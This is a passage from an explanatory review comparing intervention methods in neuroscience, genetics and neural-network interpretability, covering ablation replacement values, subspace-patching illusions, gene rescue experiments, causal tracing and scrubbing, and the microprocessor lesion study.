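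Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, so the manifold of their natural states is a diagonal line. Stimulating one of them might move the pair from (5, 5) to (10, 5), which never occurs naturally. Stimulating both could move them to (10, 10), which does occur naturally. But if a third neuron normally matches them and stays at 5, the three are now at (10, 10, 5), another unnatural state. Any intervention that breaks the normal link between a part and its surroundings creates an unnatural state on some scale. This is unavoidable, because an experiment that preserved the link could not separate the part's effect from the effects of everything that usually varies with it.

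Crude interventions are very likely to move the system off the manifold of states it enters by itself. In an N-dimensional space, a push in a random direction has on average only k/N of its squared length inside a given k-dimensional subspace. If a network's 768-dimensional residual stream varied along only 20 dimensions during a task, a random push would on average have less than 3% of its squared length in those dimensions.

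Unnatural activity can still produce useful results. Electrical stimulation of V1 makes people see unfamiliar flashes of light, so it does not reproduce normal vision, but strong stimulation makes an animal turn its gaze reflexively. Jazayeri and Afraz infer that the areas controlling gaze do not need every aspect of V1's normal activity. In other cases the result is also unnatural. Stimulating single light-sensitive cells in people's eyes, which natural light never does, produced many colour sensations, including some that the people had never experienced.

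A more selective intervention can give a clearer result. In rats that had to tell sounds apart, disturbing the auditory cortex indiscriminately made performance worse. Stimulating only the neurons that connect it to the striatum shifted the rats' choices in the direction expected from those neurons' preferred frequencies.

Negative results are the weakest evidence when the intervention produces unnatural activity, because the targeted area may be irrelevant, or it may be essential but unable to act in the state the experimenter imposed. Jazayeri and Afraz show how this could undermine a double dissociation. If activating cell type X changes behaviour A but not B, X may still contribute to B through a pattern of firing that the stimulation did not reproduce. Anderson and Sternberg leave open whether such unnatural interventions do more harm than good.

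Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can patch in an output that the component produced on another prompt. But that output may be inconsistent with the activations in the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues gave the S-Inhibition heads their activations from a prompt with the names exchanged. Those heads then signalled one position for the repeated name while the Duplicate Token heads in earlier layers still signalled the other, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces.

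### Five replacement values

Let x be a prompt and A(x) a component's output on it. Let X′ be another prompt drawn at random from the same task, and π(x) a matched prompt that differs from x only in some relevant way. The common kinds of ablation replace A(x) as follows.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | False signal it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every prompt | A value that later layers may never have received |
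| Mean | The average of A(X′) | Everything that distinguishes this prompt from others in the task | A blend that may not match any real prompt |
| Resample | A(X′) | The same as mean ablation | Information about a different prompt |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Only what differs between the matched prompts | Information about the matched prompt |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | The same as mean ablation | A value that the component may never produce |

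Suppose a component outputs 4 when the first name in a sentence repeats and 6 when the second does, and the two cases are equally common. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, far below anything later layers normally receive. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which is closer but also never occurs. Resample ablation uses 4 or 6, which both occur naturally, but half the time later layers receive the value for the wrong name. A counterfactual prompt that exchanges the names would give the wrong value every time. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main ablations by averaging over prompts with three unrelated names.

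The right ablation depends on what the researcher wants to know. A component that outputs 5 on every prompt carries no information about which name repeats. Zero ablation might still break the model, which would show that something depends on the constant, but not that the component identifies the repeated name.

#### Deleting information and adding false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing adds misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers a contradictory mixture that they never received in training. Silenced brain tissue may cause a similar problem. Slonina and colleagues suggest that other areas may treat its leftover activity as a real signal, even when that activity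 carries no information about the sound.

Li and Janson wanted to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, so they asked how well the model could perform without the component's information. They defined

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with A set to a, intact model)

where L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's, and the average is over prompts from the task. No formula gives a*, so they start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent, adjusting the value in small steps that reduce L.

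Optimal ablation never does more average damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. It uses the constant that does the least average damage, and zero and the mean are among the candidates. Resample ablation uses many values, and its average damage is the average of the damage that each value would do if used on every prompt. That average cannot be lower than the damage from the least harmful value, and the optimal constant does at least as well as that value. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement there depends on the prompt and may leak useful information about it.

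Li and Janson measured every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The table compares the damage from optimal ablation with the damage from each other method for the median component. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
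|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation, and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation, to false signals. These estimates depend on treating the best constant, a*, as the right stand-in for "no information". a* carries no information about the particular prompt, but the search fits it to the task. If every prompt calls for a name, a* can still signal to later layers that a name is needed, and optimal ablation then gives the component no credit for that signal. Li and Janson also accept that some false signals may remain, since every possible value might convey something to the model.

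Optimal and counterfactual ablation mostly agree about which components matter, with a correlation of 0.907. Both could still be wrong, but their agreement is useful for behaviours where matched prompts are hard to write.

#### What researchers use

Early studies mostly used zeros, averages or added random noise. Zhang and Nanda recommended matched prompts, as did Heimersheim and Nanda. Hu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda's work as evidence that patching results can vary with the method of corruption and the choice of metric. Li and Janson note that matched prompts work best when the two texts share nearly all their tokens. Building such prompts takes ingenuity and subjective choices for each new task, and may be impossible for broad behaviours.

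Researchers in 2026 still use different replacement values. Huang used zeros, Li and Subramani used both zeros and averages, and Punzo and colleagues used values from matched sentences. Optimal ablation takes a lot of computation when a search tries many candidate circuits, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. The researcher also has to fit these constants, and they may account for some of the circuit's performance when it is tested alone.

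### Opening a route that the model does not use

An intervention can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) shows how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction instead of replacing a component's whole output. They patch this way because a model may represent a piece of information as a direction spread across many neurons.

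If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes the activation to

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) × v

where p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the two activations. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, (d, r). Later layers ignore d and add 3 × r to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The activation is (2, 0) on a prompt whose answer is "Mary" and (−2, 0) on one whose answer is "John". Here d is disconnected, because it distinguishes the prompts but has no effect. Since r is always 0, the component contributes nothing to the logit difference on either prompt. We call r dormant because it could affect the answer if it were not 0.

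Now patch from the "Mary" prompt into the "John" prompt along different directions.

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Contribution to "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Only the disconnected direction, (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Only the dormant direction, (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | 6 |

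Along the diagonal, p_A is √2 and p_B is −√2. The patch multiplies their difference, 2√2, by the direction and adds the result, (2, 2), to the activation. The difference between the prompts comes from the disconnected number, but the patch also changes the dormant number, which can affect the answer. The patched activation, (0, 2), is unlike the activation on either prompt. A researcher who saw only the change in the answer would conclude that the diagonal represents the name and that the model uses it.

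Patching a direction in an MLP block can put the model in a state it never enters by itself. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on its output. Methods that adjust a direction until patching it produces the desired answer may combine one of these with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but normally barely varies. Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the IOI task, where a single direction in an MLP layer seemed to carry the position of the names, although the layer contributes very little to the published circuit.

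Earlier researchers had altered a model's answer to a factual question with a small change to one weight matrix, and others found that this worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route, so its success does not show where the fact is stored.

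#### Is it really an illusion?

The activation (2, 0) in the same example can also be described as the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which contribute +3 and −3 to the logit difference. In this description, the diagonal does carry the name and affect the output, but a second signal always cancels its effect. When only the diagonal is patched, the two no longer cancel. Measuring the component's total effect can't distinguish the two descriptions, because they are the same numbers written along different axes.

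Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this view but doubt that models really contain so many cancelling pairs, because their results suggest that one could find such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. For a claim about normal operation, it matters more that patching the whole component has no effect than which description is chosen. Either way, the experiment creates an imbalance that the model does not normally have.

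They still accept patching along directions in some cases. They found one direction in the residual stream that carries the same position information in the IOI task, and their experiments supported its role with evidence beyond the change in the final answer. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP block.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, still use the case to show that a successful edit need not identify the natural mechanism. The survey concerns sparse autoencoders, the kind of second network that researchers often train to extract features. These networks reproduce an activation imperfectly, so replacing it with the reconstruction adds an error of its own. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the change they want:

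edited activation = original activation + (decoded features after editing − decoded features before editing)

If the original activation is 10, its reconstruction is 9 and the edited reconstruction is 7, using the edited reconstruction directly would give 7. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions (−2) to the original activation gives 8. This correction removes the reconstruction error, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the model would ever produce the edited activation.

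The controls they list include edits that should change nothing, edits of the same size to other features, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of unrelated behaviour. Natural values are especially important in steering experiments, such as the one in which Lindsey and colleagues activated synonym features at six times their normal level. An unnatural activation undermines the conclusion if it starts a process that would not otherwise have run, but not if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers, as the reflexive gaze shifts suggest can happen in the brain.

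### What agreement between ablations can show

No intervention removes one part's contribution and changes nothing else. Zero ablation can remove a steady input that later layers need, resampling adds information from another input, and even a naturally occurring activation may conflict with the activations around it. Smaller changes limit these effects, but they can also hide part of a circuit, as swapping only the two names did in the IOI task.

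Comparing several ablations of the same component is more informative than looking for a single correct one, because their side effects differ.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation does great damage and mean ablation little | Later layers need the component's typical output more than its information about the prompt |
| Resample ablation does great damage and mean ablation little | Much of the damage comes from information about the wrong prompt |
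| Every method does great damage, including optimal ablation | The model relies on information that varies from prompt to prompt, and no constant can replace it |
| No method does much damage | The model does not use the component here, or something else makes up for its loss |

Damage under optimal ablation is the strongest single result for a claim of necessity, because any other constant would do at least as much damage. This holds only if the optimisation succeeds, since a poor search would leave avoidable damage. Little damage is weaker evidence against necessity, because the constant can supply any signal that all the prompts share, such as that a name comes next. Adding prompts that call for other kinds of word would reveal this.

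Methods that agree can still share the same errors. Every ablation in the table lets backup heads respond, so all of them may underestimate a component that has a substitute. They may also all agree about a component that nearly every task needs, because the choice of replacement value doesn't affect whether an effect is specific to one task. If the researcher has chosen a direction that mixes disconnected and dormant parts, patching along it with natural values from several prompts could produce the expected answer each time. Patching the whole component would reveal this problem because the effect would disappear, as it does in the two-number example.

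## What does a rescue experiment add?

If every kind of ablation of a component damages the model's performance, the model probably relies on information the component carries. A geneticist with equally good evidence about a missing gene would usually still have to put the gene back. If the lost trait returns, losing the gene probably caused the defect, but if it doesn't, something else may have gone wrong in the experiment.

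A mutant strain may carry an unnoticed second mutation, and a knockdown reagent may be toxic or silence other genes. *A Modular Plasmid Assembly Kit for Multigene Expression* notes that studies of mutants normally require rescue. Researchers often skip rescue after a knockdown, although a knockdown can affect dozens of unintended genes.

### A disagreement about fruit fly wings

*Validating RNAi Phenotypes in Drosophila Using a Synthetic RNAi-Resistant Transgene* (Jonchere and Bennett, 2013) used a rescue to settle a disagreement about the fruit fly gene *pico*. Both sides had used RNA interference (RNAi), in which a fly makes double-stranded RNA that matches the target gene, and its cells then destroy the gene's mRNA. In Jonchere and Bennett's flies, silencing *pico* made the wings smaller but left their shape normal. Another group, using different fly lines, had reported crumpled wings.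 That group's lines reduced *pico* activity less, but fragments of their RNA perfectly matched 19 other genes. Jonchere and Bennett checked five of these and found that four had become less active.

Jonchere and Bennett built a version of *pico* that resists the RNAi. They changed 187 of the 493 DNA letters in the targeted stretch without changing the protein, which is possible because most amino acids can be encoded in more than one way. Adding the normal gene would have been a poor control because the RNAi would also target its mRNA. That might use up enough of the reagent to spare the other 19 genes, so crumpled wings could recover even if *pico* had nothing to do with them.

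The resistant gene rescued the small wings, but the crumpled wings stayed crumpled. Losing *pico* therefore makes wings smaller, while the crumpling most likely came from silencing other genes.

The rescued wings were larger than normal because extra *pico* makes wings grow, so the added gene might merely have offset a defect with an unrelated cause. In that case, the wings should have been smaller than those of flies with the resistant gene and no RNAi, but the two looked alike. Jonchere and Bennett infer that the resistant gene produced far more of the protein than a fly normally has, so losing the fly's own supply made little difference. *Specificity of RNAi, LNA and CRISPRi as loss-of-function methods in transcriptional analysis* recommends routine rescue experiments, but advises researchers to restore a gene's activity to its natural level.

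*Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) recommends a similar rescue, using mRNA that lacks the morpholino's binding site. If it works, researchers should repeat it with mRNA that makes no working protein, to check that the protein, and not the injection of RNA, caused the recovery. But even careful controls did not remove the mismatch between knockdowns and mutants.

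A different kind of rescue can expose toxicity. Morpholinos can kill cells by activating *p53*, so *Ectopically expressed Slc34a2a sense-antisense transcripts cause a cerebellar phenotype in zebrafish embryos* knocked down *p53* as well as the target gene, *Dicer*. This partly rescued the embryos, but only at high doses of the *Dicer* morpholino, which suggests that some of the damage at those doses came from toxicity.

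### Putting a gene back in chosen cells

Researchers can also restore a gene only in certain cells to learn where it acts. Holley, Shedd and colleagues (2022), in *A sound-driven cortical phase-locking change in the Fmr1 KO mouse*, did this with *Fmr1*, the gene whose loss causes fragile X syndrome, a form of intellectual disability. Mice without the gene have too much fast "gamma" activity, and activity in their auditory cortex synchronizes less consistently with a pulsing sound. The researchers restored the gene in one population of neurons, mostly in the inferior colliculus, an early stage of the hearing pathway. Synchronization returned to normal for sounds that pulsed 13 to 30 times a second, but the excess gamma activity remained.

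The first defect therefore depends on losing *Fmr1* in these neurons. The evidence that the second defect does not depend on this loss is weaker, because the gene may have become active up to ten days later than normal, perhaps too late to help. The control mice, which were supposed to lack the gene's protein, still had about 16% of the normal amount. They did not show several of the defects seen in mice with no protein, so the experiment could not test whether restoring the gene would rescue those defects. A rescue can also repair one defect and still leave the animal in a new state. The mice with the restored gene kept time unusually well with faster sounds, which neither normal mice nor the controls did.

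Holley and colleagues call their experiment a test of necessity, but other biologists call the same design a test of sufficiency. An example from roundworm research appears in *Semantic representation of neural circuit knowledge in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Prakash, Van Auken and colleagues, 2023). Worms normally avoid carbon dioxide, but those without a working *npr-1* gene do not. The avoidance returned when the original researchers restored the gene in groups of neurons that included a type called URX. They concluded that *npr-1* activity in URX was "sufficient", while allowing that other neurons might contribute.

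In another experiment, restoring a serotonin receptor gene, *ser-1*, in muscle partly brought back serotonin's effect on egg laying. Prakash and colleagues say this suggests the gene is "required" there. A second copy of the gene, which did not seem to be active in the egg-laying muscles, failed to rescue the worms. That supports their interpretation, although a failed rescue can have other causes.

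The two labels are compatible because one applies to the gene's presence and the other to its absence. If restoring *Fmr1* in one population of neurons prevents a defect, the gene's presence there is sufficient for normal activity in a mouse that lacks the gene elsewhere. In that same mouse, the gene's absence from those neurons is necessary for the defect. Neither statement implies that deleting the gene only in those neurons would cause the defect. In an earlier study of sound-induced seizures in these mice, restoring *Fmr1* in chosen neurons prevented the seizures, but deleting it only there did not cause them. The seizures may require the loss of the gene in several places at once, as in an AND gate.

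### Putting back an altered or foreign gene

A rescue can also show which part of a gene matters. Jonchere and Bennett suggest further altering a resistant gene so that its protein lacks one region or has a different amino acid. If the cells make this protein in normal amounts but the trait does not return, the altered part was probably important.

Another option is to use a gene from a different species. It may differ enough from the host's gene to resist the knockdown, and a successful rescue also shows that the two proteins can do the same job. In one case described in *Zebrafish Models for Ectopic Mineralization Disorders*, mouse mRNA completely reversed the effects of a knockdown in zebrafish. The paper also warns that, for many genes, delivering mRNA to every cell rarely produces a true rescue.

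Yeast geneticists have done this on a larger scale. *Systematic Humanization of the Yeast Cytoskeleton* identified 106 testable pairs of human and yeast genes for parts of the cell's internal skeleton and tested whether each human gene could keep yeast alive after the loss of its yeast counterpart. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* reports that more than half of the human genes its authors' group had tested could not replace the yeast gene. According to the review, such a gene may still do the same job in humans. Jonchere and Bennett point out that even small differences can prevent a protein from working with its new partners.

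### Why full restoration proves nothing in a network

The obvious equivalent in a neural network is to ablate a component and then restore its original output. But a network with fixed weights gives the same result, apart from rounding, whenever it performs the same computation. If A(x) is the component's normal output on prompt x, then

model on x with A set to A(x) = model on x

because setting the output to A(x) leaves it as it was. Researchers often report a recovery fraction:

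recovery = (damage from the ablation − damage that remains after restoration) / damage from the ablation

Restoring everything the ablation removed undoes all the damage, so recovery is 1. This is true of a Name Mover, a random head, and a set of neurons with nothing in common, so the result cannot support any claim about what a component does.

Full restoration shows only that the code can undo its own intervention. It would not even reveal the coding error Huang found, because a program that saves and restores the same wrong numbers still produces perfect recovery.

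A biological rescue is informative because it can fail. Geneticists insert a new copy of one gene but leave any second mutation, off-target damage or late development as it was. Restoring an activation is more like returning the animal to its state before the injury. A network rescue could fail in a similar way if researchers retrained the model after removing the component, because the other weights would have changed.

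A rescue in a network with fixed weights is informative only if researchers put back less than they removed, or something different.

| What the researcher restores | Closest biological design | What a success can show |
|---|---|---|
| The exact activation, everywhere | None | The code can undo the ablation |
| The exact activation, but only in some heads or at some positions | The normal gene in chosen cells | Where the contribution matters |
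| A substitute that keeps only what the hypothesis says matters | A knockdown-resistant or mutated gene | Whether the hypothesis includes what later components need |
| An activation from another prompt | Another species' gene | Whether the component's signal has the same effect in a new setting |

The resistant *pico* gene is an especially close match for a substitute based on a hypothesis. Jonchere and Bennett believed that the protein mattered, not the exact DNA sequence, so they changed the sequence without changing the protein. Freezing backup heads after an ablation is also informative because it restores only some of what changed.

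### Restoring only part

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used partial restoration to find out when attention heads matter. One task was time arithmetic, such as finding the time some hours after a given time. On this task, ablating five selected heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats. On the other tasks, the same ablation lowered it by at most 0.486 nats.

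Quirke then restored the heads' normal outputs at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens. Restoring all five heads at the prompt repaired 0.722 of the damage, and restoring them at the answer repaired 0.478. These fractions add up to 1.2, but restoring the heads at both sets of tokens must give exactly 1. The contributions therefore overlap, and each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

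Individual heads gave clearer results. For the highest-ranked head, L0H0 (head 0 of layer 0), restoring it over only the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, and restoring it at the answer repaired 0.06. For L23H12, the head that mattered most for ordinary arithmetic, the figures were 0.02 at the prompt and 1.00 at the answer. These results show that L0H0 matters while the model reads the question and L23H12 matters while it produces the answer, but they don't show what either head contributes.

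#### Causal tracing

Denoising is also a partial rescue. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used a well-known version called causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The researcher then restores the clean activations in one place at a time and records which restorations bring "Paris" back.

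Even if restoring one layer brings the answer back, that layer may not store the fact, and editing its weights may not be the best way to change the fact. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the place where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) recounts.

The two results are compatible. A restored activation may carry information that earlier layers retrieved, and an edit may work by changing a later step or activating a dormant route. The finding therefore undermines inferring where information is stored from a successful rescue, but it doesn't refute causal tracing as a way to follow information through a model.

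### Restoring a substitute

To test whether a component carries a particular piece of information, a researcher can replace its activation with one that should be equivalent, or with one that should change the answer in a predictable way. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the second approach in 2020 and 2021 and called it interchange interventions. Miller and colleagues note that the name has also been used for activation patching in general. In Geiger's version, unlike in ordinary patching, researchers first write down an algorithm and work out what each swap should do.

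Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that one component holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but replaces that component's activation with its activation from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. Different hypotheses about what the component holds predict different outputs.

| What the component holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
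| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

An answer of 12 is good evidence for the hypothesis because few kinds of damage would produce it. But it does not prove that the network uses the whole algorithm. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, two different algorithms passed a test of this kind.

#### Causal scrubbing

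Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. If the component in the example holds only the sum of the first two numbers, replacing its activation on 1 + 2 + 3 with its activation on 2 + 1 + 8 should still give 6, because that sum is 3 in both cases. If the answer changes, the component carries something else that matters, such as the first number by itself.

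Causal scrubbing applies such swaps to the whole network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the procedure as working back through every connection. Outside the proposed circuit, the researcher replaces each activation with one from a random input. Inside the circuit, the researcher chooses the replacement at random from inputs that give the relevant step of the proposed algorithm the same value. Running a circuit in isolation leaves everything inside it untouched. Because causal scrubbing also swaps activations inside the circuit, it tests an explanation of what the parts do as well as a list of parts.

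Researchers measure how much of the original behaviour survives. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that a large increase in the model's prediction error means the hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect.

Wang and colleagues did something close to one step of this procedure on the S-Inhibition heads. If these heads carried only the position of the repeated name, patching in activations from a prompt with the same position but the other name repeated would leave the logit difference unchanged. The patch halved it, so the position-only hypothesis fails.

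Causal scrubbing can reduce to full restoration. The more detail a hypothesis includes, the fewer inputs count as equivalent. If the hypothesis is that every number in every activation matters, the only equivalent input is the original one. Each swap then puts back the activation that was already there, and the hypothesis passes perfectly without explaining anything. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis leaves out much of the detail.

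*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction, the framework that includes interchange interventions. One likely reason is that scrubbing checks only whether the behaviour is preserved, while interchange interventions also check whether it changes as predicted.

Causal scrubbing can also take a lot of computation, because a component may feed the output by many routes and each route needs its own swaps. In a chain of ten steps with two routes between each pair of neighbours, there are 512 routes from first to last. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) says that this exponential growth makes the method impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses. The paper's method, ACDC, was developed from causal scrubbing but tests only which connections matter, not what information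 they carry.

### Moving an activation to another prompt

Quirke also tested whether a head that passes a rescue experiment encodes the operation the prompt asks for. If L0H0 encodes an instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should make the model add.

Activations from the addition prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. But in a control, activations from a prompt that called for the same operation as the target raised their own prompt's answer by 1.338 nats. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the activation carries general information about the prompt it came from. Without the same-operation control, the first result would have looked like a transfer of addition.

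Eight of the heads or sets of heads in Quirke's main comparison had their effect mostly at the prompt, and none passed the transfer test. The table shows five of them. The Llama and Mistral models each have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source prompt's answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, time arithmetic | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
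| Llama, properties of digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

These heads were also selectively necessary for their tasks, and a simple classifier could decode information about the task from their activations. But passing all of those tests did not predict transfer.

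Quirke included another control, which patched a prompt's own activations back into it, and reports almost no effect. This shows that the patching code does not disturb the model, but it is not evidence about the heads, because it is another case of full restoration.

#### Could the test have found a transfer?

Repeated failures mean little if the method could never succeed, so Quirke looked for cases in which a transfer should work. Earlier researchers had found "function vectors", directions in a model's activations that can make it perform a task. Adding one to Qwen on prompts that did not specify a task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, adding the same vector never worked.

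For a harder check, Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of the three networks, a single position held a compact signal for the operation. Changing that signal made the network perform the other operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change of the same size. The other two networks did not form a strong signal of this kind, so they provide no evidence on whether the test works.

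Neither check covers the main experiment, which patched the output of attention heads in a large model whose prompt called for a different operation. Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task, and gives no confidence intervals. A few heads may also be too small a part of the model to change the operation by themselves. The failures show that a good rescue does not guarantee transfer, but they do not rule out a portable signal for the operation in these models.

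A transplanted activation may also fail because it conflicts with the components around it, as a human gene can in yeast. But transfers sometimes succeed in language models. Exchanging S-Inhibition activations made GPT-2 small prefer "John" to "Mary", the kind of specific, predictable mistake that Quirke's test is meant to detect.

#### A rescue that makes things worse

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, provide an example of how the word "rescue" can mislead. They studied pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "can" and "cannot", and measured

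score = log-probability of a target word after the affirmative sentence − its log-probability after the negated one

They counted a positive score as a failure to respond to the negation. They set the outputs of the most influential heads to zero in the negated sentence, and the score rose. For the rescue, they gave those heads their activations from the affirmative sentence. The score rose again, moving further from its original value.

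A rescue in the biological sense would have restored the score. Al Mofael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was not meant to do this, and present it as evidence that the heads are sufficient to reintroduce an "affirmative bias". But putting activations from the opposite sentence into a run is noising by the usual definitions. It can show that the heads carry information that differs between the sentences, but not that they can restore the model's response to negation. Their "null patch" necessarily had no effect, because it gave the negated sentence its own activations.

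The claim of an affirmative bias is also doubtful. The intervention changes only the negated run, so a higher score means the target word became less likely in that run. For this type of sentence, the word was already more likely, on average, after the affirmative version. If the transplanted activations had made the model treat the negated sentence as affirmative, the word should have become more likely and the score should have moved towards zero.

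On 360 sentence pairs from xNot360, an outside test set, the average score was 0.762 normally, 0.755 after the ablation and 0.764 after the rescue. Al Mofael and colleagues define a higher score as worse, yet they say that the rescue restored performance above its baseline. The changes are less than 0.01, too small to support much of a conclusion. A better test would replace the heads' activations with those from other negated sentences. If the heads carry only the negation, the score should not change.

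## Do these tests find the right answer when the answer is known?

Researchers have run most of these tests on networks that nobody fully understands, so they cannot check whether a test gave the right verdict. Some have therefore tried the tests on systems whose workings they already knew, such as a computer chip or a network compiled from a program. These trials can expose tests that accept a circuit made of the wrong parts, or that accept the right parts without showing how they produce the behaviour.

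### Removing transistors from a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari game console. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) and their connections, and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip still drew the game's first frame.

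| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

About 5% of the transistors were therefore necessary for one game but not for the other two. By the usual reasoning, some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor is part of a simple device, such as an adder, that any program can use. Donkey Kong presumably needs some operation at start-up that the other two games don't, and a fourth game might need it too.

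The necessity result was correct, since the game did fail. It also passed a test of specificity. If one transistor breaks only Donkey Kong and another breaks only Space Invaders, the pair forms a double dissociation, although neither game has its own hardware. The problem is the choice of tasks. The three games are a tiny sample of what the chip can run, and each uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step. A transistor stuck on may also cause failures that a missing one would not, much as the damage from an ablation depends on the replacement value.

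Brown (2014) had already made a related point with a parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers hit with a hammer and picks out the few whose only fault is the display. Their damage overlaps at the video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for the display. Her conclusion is true, unlike the Donkey Kong one, but it doesn't give anyone enough information to build a video card.

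More detail would not necessarily help. Jonas and Kording had a wiring diagram complete enough to simulate the whole chip, but their experiments still did not lead them to the account of registers and adders that engineering students learn. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which discusses their study, defines reverse engineering as a summary of the computation that is both faithful and economical. By that definition, a simulation of every transistor is faithful but not a summary.

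### How far is a chip like a brain?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have far more redundancy than chips, they rewire themselves as they learn, and their software is not separate from their hardware. Anthony Zador largely agrees with Jonas and Kording that current methods may never reveal how the brain computes.

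SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post, objects that the experiment mixes levels of description. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, so a fair test would measure how removing a transistor affects general abilities such as arithmetic and memory, rather than games, which belong to the software. The post adds that brain lesions often remove specific functions, which one would not expect if the brain worked like a chip.

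Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains requires caution, but argue that the chip should be the easier case because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any manipulation. The objection about redundancy doesn't support the method either, because removing one component is less informative when others can take over its role.

A language model falls somewhere between a brain and a chip. It stores its abilities in its weights, as a brain does in its connections, but the prompt determines which of many tasks those weights perform, much as a program does for a chip. Removing the coarse circuits that Li and Subramani extracted damaged other tasks almost as much as the circuits' own, so these circuits look much like the 1,560 transistors that every game needed.

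### Removing parts in combination

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, investigated whether removing combinations of parts is more informative. They used a small neural network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the network's layout. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

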